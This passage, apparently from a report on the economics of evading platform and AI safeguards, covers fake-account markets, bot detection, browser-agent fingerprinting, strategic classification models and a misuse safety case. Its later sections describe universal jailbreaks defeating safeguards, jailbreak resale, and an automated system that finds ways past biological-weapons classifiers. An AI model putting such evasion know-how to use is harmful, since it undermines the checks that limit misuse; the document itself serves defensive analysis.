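Twitter then suspended the accounts, first in batches of 10,000 and 100,000 and then the rest. It monitored appeals at each step to check whether it was suspending honest users. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter judged 93% of those appeals to be fraudulent. Thomas and colleagues concluded that fewer than six suspensions in 100,000 were mistakes. The true figure may be higher, since people who rarely used their accounts may not have noticed the suspension or bothered to appeal.

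The researchers estimated that the operation disabled 95% of the merchants' accounts. They immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks, and found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. One merchant wrote, "Don't know what twitter has done", and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts.

Two weeks later, the researchers bought 6,879 accounts, of which Twitter had suspended 54%. Merchants had started to recover by registering fresh accounts.

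Advertised prices and delivery times hardly changed, but working accounts had become much more expensive to supply. If accounts sell for 4 cents each, a working one costs about 9 cents when 54% are already suspended and 40 cents when 90% are. Either the buyer or a merchant who promises replacements pays the extra cost.

Merchants may have recovered without working out how Twitter recognised them. Twitter had run the classifier on past registrations but had not yet built it into the sign-up process, so new accounts could survive even if merchants made them in the same way. The last reported purchase came only two weeks after the suspension, so the study can't show whether the market fully recovered.

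### What a fake verification costs now

Many more platforms now ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of getting someone else to receive that code. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

The price of verifying a fake account varies widely by country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

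A seller of fake accounts can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms. If a $5 card is used to verify one account on each of 100 platforms, it adds 5 cents to the cost of each account. Phone checks therefore become cheaper to evade as more platforms adopt them, unless the platforms share information about suspicious numbers.

Cheap verifications often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, which companies can buy in bulk online, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

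High prices for verifying fake accounts in one country protect a platform only if the account's country matters. WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's phone number, so someone who wants to influence voters in Japan needs a Japanese number on those platforms, but could post about Japanese politics from a Facebook account verified with a British number. This probably explains why verifications averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but $0.10 for Instagram and X. Prices also rose before 61 national elections by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, with no such link for Facebook or Instagram, which fits this explanation.

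Russia has since banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025, sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but they still sold those with foreign numbers, some of them from within Russia.

Basic phone verification hasn't become noticeably more expensive since the Twitter study, when Thomas and colleagues saw bulk offers of 10 to 15 cents. The comparison is rough because they recorded a few advertisements, while the Cambridge index averages many countries. Buying an account is only part of the cost of evasion, because the account has to last. In a 2024 experiment by StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, X removed half of the fake accounts identified.

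### Bots that pass for people

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) studied three groups of Twitter bots that imitated real users. One group of almost 1,000 worked for a candidate in a mayoral election in Rome. Their profiles had stolen photos and invented biographies, and they had thousands of followers, most of them real people. They posted a few times a day, mainly song lyrics, quotations and videos, but they all shared each of the candidate's posts within minutes. The other two groups promoted a phone app and products on Amazon.

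Cresci and colleagues checked several years later which accounts still existed. Twitter had suspended 99% of the crude bots that posted scam links and 73.5% of the fake followers that the researchers had bought. It had suspended only 4.6% of the election bots, 3.8% of the app bots and none of the Amazon bots. These last three groups survived at rates close to the 96.5% for genuine users.

People did no better. The researchers paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, after checking that they could recognise older bots. They correctly identified 91% of older bots and 92% of genuine users, but only 24% of the newer bots.

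The table gives the share of newer bots that each method caught in two test sets.

| Method | What it examined | Election bots | Amazon bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | One account at a time | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot?, an early version of Botometer | One account at a time | 21% | 95% |
| Classifier by Yang and colleagues | One account at a time | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering by Miller and colleagues | Groups, mostly by their text | 36% | 31% |
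| Clustering by Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | Groups, by links, hashtags, mentions and shares | 94% | 94% |
| "Digital DNA" | Groups, by their sequence of actions | 97% | 86% |

The last method writes each account's history as a string of letters, using one letter for each kind of action, and then looks for long stretches that many accounts share. Hundreds of people are very unlikely to post, reply and share in the same order for months, although two people may do so for an afternoon.

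*Social Fingerprinting* (2017) argues that one operator's bots share a goal, so their behaviour has to be similar in some way. The operator can give each bot its own photo, biography and taste in music, but can't easily vary the job the bots do. Anthropic used much the same approach to find the accounts that were copying Claude. The poor result for clustering by text shows that comparing accounts isn't enough if the comparison uses something the operator has already disguised.

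The test probably overstates how well the group methods work. Cresci and colleagues had originally identified the bots by comparing accounts with each other, and some of these researchers had also developed digital DNA. Half the accounts in each test set were bots, whereas a platform first has to find a suspicious group among millions of users. Single-account detection could also work, since BotOrNot? caught nearly all the Amazon bots.

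### Language models and the remaining signals

Bot operators can now have a language model rewrite every post for almost nothing, so text has become a weaker signal of whether an account is a bot. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested other signals on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A classifier using only text had an AUC of 0.83 (guessing gives 0.5), while one using account age, follower counts, profile details and the form of the username reached 0.977.

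Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to resemble human ones. On the accounts set aside for this test, the text classifier's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785, and in a harsher version to 0.466, worse than guessing. The edits couldn't affect the account-history classifier's score, because it doesn't use the text.

The data were also unusually favourable to account history. They date from 2017 and 2018, and 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. X has since started selling verification. The edits came from simple rules, not a real language model, which could have changed much more.

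Katyal acknowledges that buying an old account gets around these signals. A platform can still look for a sudden change, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. This check works less well if the new owner changes the account's behaviour gradually, and it can flag an honest user who takes up politics.

Connections between accounts are becoming easier to fake too. Bots run by language models can hold convincing conversations, but they normally don't form the kind of network that people do, so detectors that analyse connections can recognise them. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built bots that learned to imitate the structure of human networks. Text-based and connection-based detectors both became substantially worse at recognising them. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) also reports that conventional detectors perform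 worse as bots adapt their language and behaviour.

Bu and colleagues tested a botnet they had built, so their result shows what is possible but not how common such botnets are. Simpler botnets exist outside the laboratory. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

These bots make group detection harder because they no longer have to use the same words or act in the same minute. Group detection can still work because a thousand bots working for one candidate all have to support that candidate.

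### Agents that use a browser

Platforms can also observe how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. This has become more important with browser agents, AI programs that operate a real web browser for a user. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven of these agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, with 56 students. The agents and students all booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a website built for the experiment.

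The agents were easy to tell apart from the students. Their pointers jumped straight to where they clicked instead of travelling across the screen as people's do. Most agents pasted text, inserted it directly or typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. A classifier trained on such behaviour had an F1 score above 0.999, which combines how many cases it catches with how often its flags are correct.

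That score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task that wasn't in the classifier's training data. Adding technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. The lower figures are probably more realistic, because an ordinary website can't train a classifier on every task visitors might attempt.

Commercial protection did worse. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because Manus identifies itself.

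Behaviour can distinguish one company's agent from another's. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI produced almost identical network traffic but differed slightly in their mouse movements and keystrokes.

According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), the signal that gives an agent away comes from the automation software that generates its clicks and keystrokes, not from the language model's pauses to reason. A more capable model alone would therefore not hide an agent, but an update to the automation software might. Developers have some interest in such changes. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found features for avoiding detection in every open-source agent it examined. Wang and colleagues saw little active evasion in the seven agents they studied, though one, Skyvern, reported a false screen size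 and time zone.

Many people use agents for ordinary errands, so a platform that blocked every agent it recognised would wrongly reject many legitimate users. Agents could also make it easier to age accounts by keeping up plausible activity for months, but none of these studies measured that.

### When to ban

An instant ban prevents the most immediate harm but gives the seller the most information. If a platform rejects an account during sign-up, the seller knows that something about the registration triggered the rejection and can change it for the next batch. If the ban comes three weeks later, the cause could be the registration, something the buyer did or a link to another account. The merchant who didn't know what Twitter had done faced this uncertainty, since the suspension covered accounts made in many different months.

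Fake accounts can keep doing harm while a platform waits to suspend them. If 1,000 accounts each send 50 spam messages a day, a three-week delay lets through more than a million messages. Waiting does almost no harm while sellers are still storing the accounts, so a platform can identify these quietly and suspend them together before buyers use them.

A platform can also undo an account's actions without banning the account. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) reports controlled experiments on services that automate social media accounts, comparing openly blocking the services with removing their artificial actions later. The two approaches provoked different reactions, and the paper presents the choice between them as a trade-off. A platform can remove fake followers a day later with limited damage, but an AI company has to weaken an answer before the user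 sees it, as OpenAI did when it silently rerouted Codex users.

Secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to appeal, as it did in Codex. For doubtful cases, Thomas and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm their email address again, which takes an honest user a minute and reveals little about what caused the suspicion. Only 47% of the Twitter accounts the researchers bought came with the password to the linked email address, so most buyers would have been locked out. Merchants could have started including the passwords, but would then have lost the income from reselling the email accounts.

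## When gaming a gate pays: a model with numbers

Whether someone tries to get past a gate depends on how much they value access and how much effort or money evasion would take. Researchers on strategic classification study this choice as a game. In the version by Hardt and colleagues, the players are Jury, here the provider, and Contestant, here the users. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant sees the rule and may change the features it relies on. Jury wants its decisions to match what users were like before they changed anything, and Contestant wants to be accepted with as little effort or expense as possible.

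An earlier model, *Adversarial Classification* (2004) by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, treated the contest as zero-sum, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. That suits spam filtering, but Hardt and colleagues point out that a good college and a good student both benefit when the college admits the student. Similarly, OpenAI and an adult user both benefit when ChatGPT's age prediction recognises the user as an adult.

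### Moving to the threshold

A user with features x changes them to x′ when the gain from access exceeds the cost of the change, c(x, x′). Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books their parents own, which predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books, and c(x, x′) is what the extra books cost.

Suppose access depends on a single feature and is worth 1 to every user, and each unit of change in the feature subtracts k from that benefit. (Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so the gain in their paper is 2.) Changing the feature is then worthwhile for a distance of up to 1/k, so everyone within 1/k below the threshold moves up to it. If the provider raises the threshold by 1/k, only people who already met the old threshold will find it worthwhile to reach the new one.

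For example, a gate might score how adult an account looks, from 0 to 100. Before anyone games it, every adult scores at least 60 and every minor scores less. Raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of access, so k is 0.1 and users can raise their scores by up to 10 points. With the threshold at 60, minors who score between 50 and 60 get in. With the threshold at 70, even a minor who scores 59 would need effort equal to 1.1 times the value of access, so no minor gets in.

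Real gates use many signals, which makes the best rule much harder to find. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs where each state has its own price, as with buying books. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. A provider can still do better by accounting for gaming than by ignoring it. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

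### What the higher threshold costs honest users

Raising the threshold to 70 keeps every minor out, but adults who score between 60 and 70 now have to change their behaviour to keep access they were entitled to. An adult who scores 62 loses 0.8 by doing so. If these adults are spread evenly over that range, they lose 0.5 on average, half of what access is worth to them.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any threshold that is more accurate under gaming than the original also imposes a higher burden. They suggest that a provider consider thresholds between the two extremes. With a threshold of 65, minors who score between 55 and 60 still get in, while adults who score between 60 and 65 incur an average cost of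 0.25.

The burden can also fall unequally across groups. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under the paper's cost model, raising the threshold for a loan therefore widens the gap between the two groups' costs of qualifying. Groups with identical scores can also face different burdens if raising a score is harder for one of them. In the age example, an adult whose cost is 0.2 per point will add at most 5 points, so a threshold of 70 shuts out such adults if they score below 65.

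Differences in skill, like those among the phone users in Kenya, make it hard to set a good threshold. If some minors could raise their scores by 25 points while most users could manage only 10, a threshold of 70 would admit skilled minors who started at 45. A threshold of 85 would stop them, but an ordinary adult would then need to start at 75 or higher to get in.

Milli and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually, since people take time to learn how a new rule works. Honest users then don't have to meet a higher threshold before gaming has begun.

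### Signals that change without the trait

The model so far treats every change as gaming, but some changes are real improvements. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to both. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test mark and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework mark, but studying raises both, so a teacher can make studying the student's best choice by weighting the two marks suitably.

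If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, the student could gain the same points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher marks could then get the student to study at all.

A lender can use this result because borrowers can become more creditworthy, but it doesn't help the operator of an age gate. A 15-year-old can't become an adult sooner, so any effort a minor makes to look adult is gaming. Controls on cybersecurity use fall in between, because a user can get a client's permission for a test, but it is far easier to claim to have it.

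The classroom example suggests that a gate should combine signals that the real trait produces together but an impostor has to fake one by one. An adult's hours of use and topics look adult without any effort, whereas a teenager has to change both to pass as an adult. This advantage disappears when a teenager takes over an adult's account.

A gate can also discourage behaviour that is good for the user. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child-welfare tool that counts a family's use of public services as a sign of risk. Families may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of raising their score. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT uses conversation topics to predict age might similarly avoid asking about a problem at school.

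### When an account can be replaced

Someone who buys accounts mainly pays to replace the ones that the provider bans. Suppose an account costs p, and at each attempted use there is a probability q that the provider blocks the attempt and bans the account. On average the account completes (1 − q)/q uses before the ban, so the expected cost per completed use is:

pq / (1 − q)

If an account costs $20 and has a 25% chance of being banned on each use, it allows three completed uses on average, at $6.67 each. The table gives the cost per completed use for other prices and ban probabilities.

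| Price of an account | 5% chance of a ban | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.05 | $6.67 | $20 | $180 |
| $40 | $2.11 | $13.33 | $40 | $360 |

Doubling the price of an account doubles the cost per completed use, but doubling the ban probability from 25% to 50% triples it, because the average account completes one use instead of three. At low ban rates, better detection has little advantage over a higher price. Raising the ban probability from 1% to 2% slightly more than doubles the cost per use of a $20 account, from about 20 cents to 41 cents.

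Evasion pays when a completed use is worth more than it costs. If a use is worth v and an account costs p, the buyer breaks even at a ban probability of v/(p + v). To make a $10 use unprofitable, the provider would have to stop more than 25% of attempts if an account cost $30, but more than 99.6% if it cost 4 cents, the median price in the Twitter study. Raising the price from 4 cents to $1 would lower the required rate to about 91%. Making very cheap accounts slightly more expensive may be easier than building a classifier that almost never misses.

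The formula assumes that the provider blocks the attempt that leads to the ban. If the provider instead answers first and bans the account afterwards, every attempt succeeds and the cost per use falls to pq, or $5 in the first example. That cost cannot exceed the $20 price of the account, even if the provider detects every misuse.

The risk of a mistaken ban accumulates for honest users too, as strikes did in the Codex example. At a 0.1% risk per use, someone who used the service 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of losing their account.

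### When buyers share an account

If ten people share a $20 account, each pays $2 at the start. But if every attempted use still carries a 25% risk of a ban, the account completes an average of three uses in total, at the same $6.67 each. Sharing doesn't lower the average cost per use for people who would otherwise have kept using their own account until the provider banned it.

Sharing an account does help someone who wants to use it only once. Alone, that person would expect to spend $26.67 on accounts before one attempt succeeded, and would have no use for the working account afterwards. Sharing lowers their average cost to $6.67.

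Sharing lowers the average cost much more if the risk of a ban depends on time rather than use, as in the earlier example of a relay sharing a subscription. The cost per use then falls by 90% if ten customers each make as many requests as one person would. However, ten people's mixed hours and topics may make an account easier to recognise. If sharing raised the ban probability per use from 25% to 40%, the cost per completed use would double to $13.33.

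Careful customers also subsidise reckless ones. Suppose ten customers use a shared account equally often. Nine have a 5% chance of causing a ban at each use, and the other has a 50% chance. With their own accounts, the careful customers would each pay $1.05 per completed use and the reckless one would pay $20. Sharing an account brings the average cost to $2.10. A relay that charges everyone the same therefore makes risky use much cheaper, unless it screens its customers.

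### When users don't know the rule

Most users of a real gate have to guess the rule. When Björkegren and colleagues paid Kenyan participants to look like high earners, the scoring rule rewarded more outgoing calls and fewer outgoing texts. Participants who didn't see the rule made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts than in weeks without an incentive. Those who saw it made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. These estimates are noisy, but they suggest that people can change their behaviour in the wrong direction when the rule is hidden.

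Honest people can also guess a secret rule badly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* simulated loan applications with 20,222 records from Prosper, a US peer-to-peer lender. The simulated applicants guessed the rule from examples of the lender's decisions. Keeping the rule secret instead of publishing it raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and by about 4 points when they saw 4,096.

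The simulated lender had raised its threshold to account for gaming, so some qualified applicants had to improve their applications to get a loan. Those who didn't know where the threshold was often fell short. When applicants had few examples, roughly half of the qualified ones missed out on a loan they would have got under a published rule.

Keeping the rule secret worked better in Kenya, even when the rule was designed to resist gaming, probably because nobody had to change their behaviour to get an accurate score. But if a provider raises its threshold and hides it, honest users have to work out how much they must change their behaviour.

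People also learn from each other, which favours those with useful contacts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* describes a borrower who would have got a loan with her true details. The lender had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she wrongly concluded that she had to change her application, and she was refused because of the changes. Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn that secrecy favours insiders. A relay operator with thousands of accounts can see which ones stay open, while an honest user sees only what happens to their own. Secrecy makes appeals harder, and over time it may therefore also hide a gate's rule from honest users better than from professional evaders.

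### Whether retraining settles down

A provider can respond to gaming by retraining its classifier, but users then respond to the new version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a rule "performatively stable" if it best fits the behaviour that appears once the rule is in use, so retraining on that behaviour produces the same rule.

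Their guarantee that retraining reaches a stable rule requires the rule to have only a small influence on behaviour. Suppose the first retraining raises a threshold by 10 points, and users' response to each change makes another change necessary, half as large. The next changes are 5 points and 2.5 points, and the threshold settles 20 points above where it started. If each change were 1.2 times as large as the one before, the threshold would never settle.

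*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that retraining can settle even when the rule's influence is strong. This requires that at least a small part of the outcome does not depend on the model, and that the provider suitably limits how far each retraining moves the rule.

The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes behaviour changes smoothly, without modelling what individual users want. Smooth change is more plausible for millions of separate users than for a relay operator who can change thousands of accounts in a day. A stable rule can still burden honest users. If the threshold in the age example settled at 70, adults who scored between 60 and 70 would still have to raise their scores to pass.

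Couto and colleagues modelled lenders and borrowers who gradually adopt whatever has worked best for others like them. In the basic version, half of the borrowers are creditworthy, and a lender gains 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. From every starting point they tried, all lenders became strict, creditworthy borrowers paid extra to qualify, and the others faked their applications.

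When moderate lenders could recognise faked applications, 96% of starting points led to a much better result, in which lenders stayed moderate, creditworthy borrowers paid nothing extra and the others improved their finances. In another version, lenders couldn't recognise all faking, but strict lenders told rejected borrowers how to improve. This sometimes produced cycles in which lenders relaxed their standards, faking increased and lenders became strict again.

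It remains unclear whether a provider should retrain faster. When Couto and colleagues made lenders adapt five times as fast, in a version where 85% of borrowers were creditworthy, the share of starting points that ended with moderate lenders accepting faked applications rose from 30% to 52%. A 2021 paper by Tijana Zrnic and colleagues found that faster updating reduced the risk for both sides. Couto and colleagues think the results may differ because their model has many lenders instead of one. The better outcomes in their model also depend on unqualified people being able to improve, so there is less reason to expect them with an age gate.

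### Accepting people at random

A sharp threshold encourages gaming because one extra point can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, suggest making the probability of acceptance rise gradually. If each extra point costs a tenth of the value of access and raises the chance of acceptance by no more than 10 percentage points, nobody gains by gaming their score.

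The table applies this to the age example, with 1,000 minors whose scores are spread evenly between 50 and 60 and 1,000 adults whose scores are spread evenly between 60 and 70. In the random design, the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0% at a score of 55 to 100% at 65. The total loss counts each wrong decision as 1 and adds the effort adults spend to qualify.

| Design | Minors let in | Adults refused | What adults pay | Total loss |
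|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 60 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Threshold at 70 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Random acceptance between 55 and 65 | 125 | 125 | 0 | 250 |

Random acceptance has the lowest total loss. This fits Braverman and Garg's finding that, for many kinds of cost, the most efficient rule gives nobody a reason to change their features. But random acceptance refuses 125 adults by chance, which would be hard to explain to them if they appealed. Braverman and Garg also note that the law may require a provider to treat people with identical features the same way.

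Random acceptance is also unstable. Once users stop gaming, the provider can see their true scores and would make fewer mistakes with a sharp threshold at 60. If it switches, users benefit from gaming again. The design therefore works only if users believe the provider will keep its promise not to switch.

Because accounts are replaceable, a minor whom the gate refused could also try again with a new one, much as some platforms let Australian children repeat age checks. To prevent this, the provider would have to recognise the same person across accounts, which usually requires some proof of identity.

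Braverman and Garg suggest making the signals less precise, since a provider can more easily commit to collecting less information than to ignoring information it already has. In some of their examples, noisier signals made decisions more accurate and also fairer between groups that differ in how easily they can game the signals.

### Checking people at random

A provider can also ask a random share of users for proof. Honest users can usually pass this check, whereas a lottery for access would turn some of them away. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) treats such checks as an expected penalty for faking, equal to the probability of detection times what the person loses if caught.

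In their example, earning a real credential lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.6, and overstating their assets lowers it by 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is accepted. If the provider detects 5% of fakes, faking lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant fakes. At 40% detection, faking lowers it by 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. The two options are equal at 20%. Above that level, this applicant is already deterred, and further checks produce more mistaken accusations against honest people.

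Doubling the penalty deters this applicant as much as doubling the detection rate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while society is better off with more checks and milder penalties.

If accounts are replaceable, a permanent ban is a mild penalty for a relay, though an honest user could lose their only account. The provider then has to detect more of the misuse or attach the penalty to a verified identity, as in OpenAI's cyber programme.

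The provider also gains little by hiding how often it checks accounts. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, people respond to the rate they expect, so secrecy weakens deterrence if they underestimate the rate. A provider could publish the rate without revealing which signals make a check more likely.

### What a delayed ban has to achieve

The account calculation also shows roughly when delaying a ban is worthwhile. If accounts cost $20 and each use has a 25% chance of detection, a buyer who is banned immediately on detection completes three uses on average, at $6.67 each. If the provider instead allows the detected use and the next ten to hide the detection, the average rises to 14 uses and the cost per use falls to $1.43.

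The delay makes evasion cheaper than immediate bans would, unless evaders would learn enough from immediate bans to cut their chance of detection from 25% to about 7% or less. The delay gives the provider ten more uses to examine before it decides, which should reduce mistaken bans, but it also allows 11 more completed uses per account.

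## Evasion effort in a safety case for AI misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from a British defence standard and applies it to AI misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of helping with serious harm. Once that stops being true, it has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

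In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a hypothetical developer's argument that its safeguards adequately limit misuse. They measure filters, identity checks and account bans by how much time a person needs to get past each one.

### From evasion effort to expected harm

The hypothetical developer wants to show that the expected harm from its assistant stays below a chosen threshold. The developer considers only novices, meaning people with little experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

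Experts write a set of requests that represent the path to harm. Paid testers then try to get answers, using any wording they like, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an assistant without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got fulfilled in a given time.

Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust this time to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

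The developer then converts time into harm. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how much damage a success does, how long people persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Expected annual harm is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. Safeguards lower that chance by using up time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

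Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per month with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for all r requests. A novice who spends r/Q months on the project and E(r) on evasion has the same chance of success (p_post) as one who spends only r/Q months with an unguarded assistant (p_pre). Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that novices would do with no assistant. The paper's formula for that baseline contains p_pre, which appears to be a misprint.

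Suppose a novice makes 20 requests for each month of work. Each request takes a day of jailbreaking, and the developer bans the account after every ten requests. Replacing an account takes five days. Each month of work then requires another 20 days of jailbreaking and 10 days of replacing accounts, so the safeguards double the length of every project. Someone who gives up after eight months gets only as far as they would have in four without the safeguards. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

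| Novice gives up after | Attempts a year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance, unguarded assistant | Chance, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 months | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 8 months | 10 | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.8 successes a year, or $8 million of damage if each success does $10 million. Without safeguards, it would add $38 million a year. A developer with a threshold of $10 million could release the assistant only with its safeguards.

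Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. They recommend choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

### Three months to respond

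Clymer and colleagues' numerical example covers the period after release. They simulated novices who start their attempts at random times, then introduced a universal jailbreak (a technique that works on almost any request) that defeats all the safeguards at once. Risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed time to use the assistant's help. The developer has promised to fix such problems within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant, so it can act before then.

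Both figures are illustrative. The three months depend on the example's other settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one month as arbitrary.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month starts only when it notices the jailbreak, so the developer has about two months to notice it. To keep its estimate current, the developer has testers search for new jailbreaks for as long as the assistant is deployed, including on social media and black markets, and gives them money to buy what they find.

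A period without new jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who can earn $100 with a jailbreak today, or $200 by saving it until models are twice as capable. This gives the attacker a reason to wait, although the growth rate is an assumption and the developer might fix the weakness in the meantime.

Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle threats that need only a few days or a few requests. This limits the method's use in cybersecurity, where one working exploit may be enough. Banning a user after the model has answered also does little in such cases.

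### Selling jailbreaks and accounts

The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which assumes that every novice finds their own way around the safeguards. If one skilled person finds a universal jailbreak and sells it, E(r) falls to almost nothing for every buyer. In the invented example, expected successes would then return to 4.5 a year. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. If an easy-to-use jailbreak doubled the attempts to 200, with the same mix of persistence, there would be nine successes a year and the assistant would account for $83 million of damage.

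The hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks itself when their price falls to what a novice might pay. Anthropic similarly pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch black markets, according to its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic considers a secret sale to a dangerous novice unlikely, because every one of the seller's customers would have to choose not to claim the reward.

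Fifty customers paying $1,000 each can together outbid that reward, although a single novice with $30,000 can't. Customers who only rent access to a jailbreak also can't hand it in for the reward. Anthropic says it watches for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays for them.

Buying accounts in bulk saves only the time spent replacing them. In the example, a month of work would take 20 extra days instead of 30, so eight months of effort would produce 4.8 months of progress instead of four. The novice would use about ten accounts, which even at $100 each would cost $1,000, a small part of the budget. Cheap accounts matter much more when the provider relies mainly on bans, as Anthropic did against laboratories that copied Claude's answers to ordinary coding questions.

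Account pooling also weakens monitoring like that of Brown and colleagues, so a developer that measured its ban rate using testers with one account each would overestimate how much bans delay misuse.

### Testers who don't adapt

Testers who don't learn from failed attacks also overestimate how hard evasion is. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, combined known jailbreak techniques into about 1,500 attacks and tried them on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the attacks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks, at under $300 each.

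FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to a refusal, and it presents the test as a minimum standard. That caution is justified, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. A developer that estimated E(r) from the fixed set of attacks would have had no successful evasion to measure on that model, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

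Even adaptive testing can go out of date quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and compared it with outside hackers on eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the hackers had weeks or months.

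Anthropic can use this system to find weaknesses before attackers do. But if attackers built something similar, an evasion time measured with human testers could greatly overestimate how long they would need. The developer would have to repeat the test when attackers' tools improve, even if its own safeguards hadn't changed.

### What the laboratories' documents say

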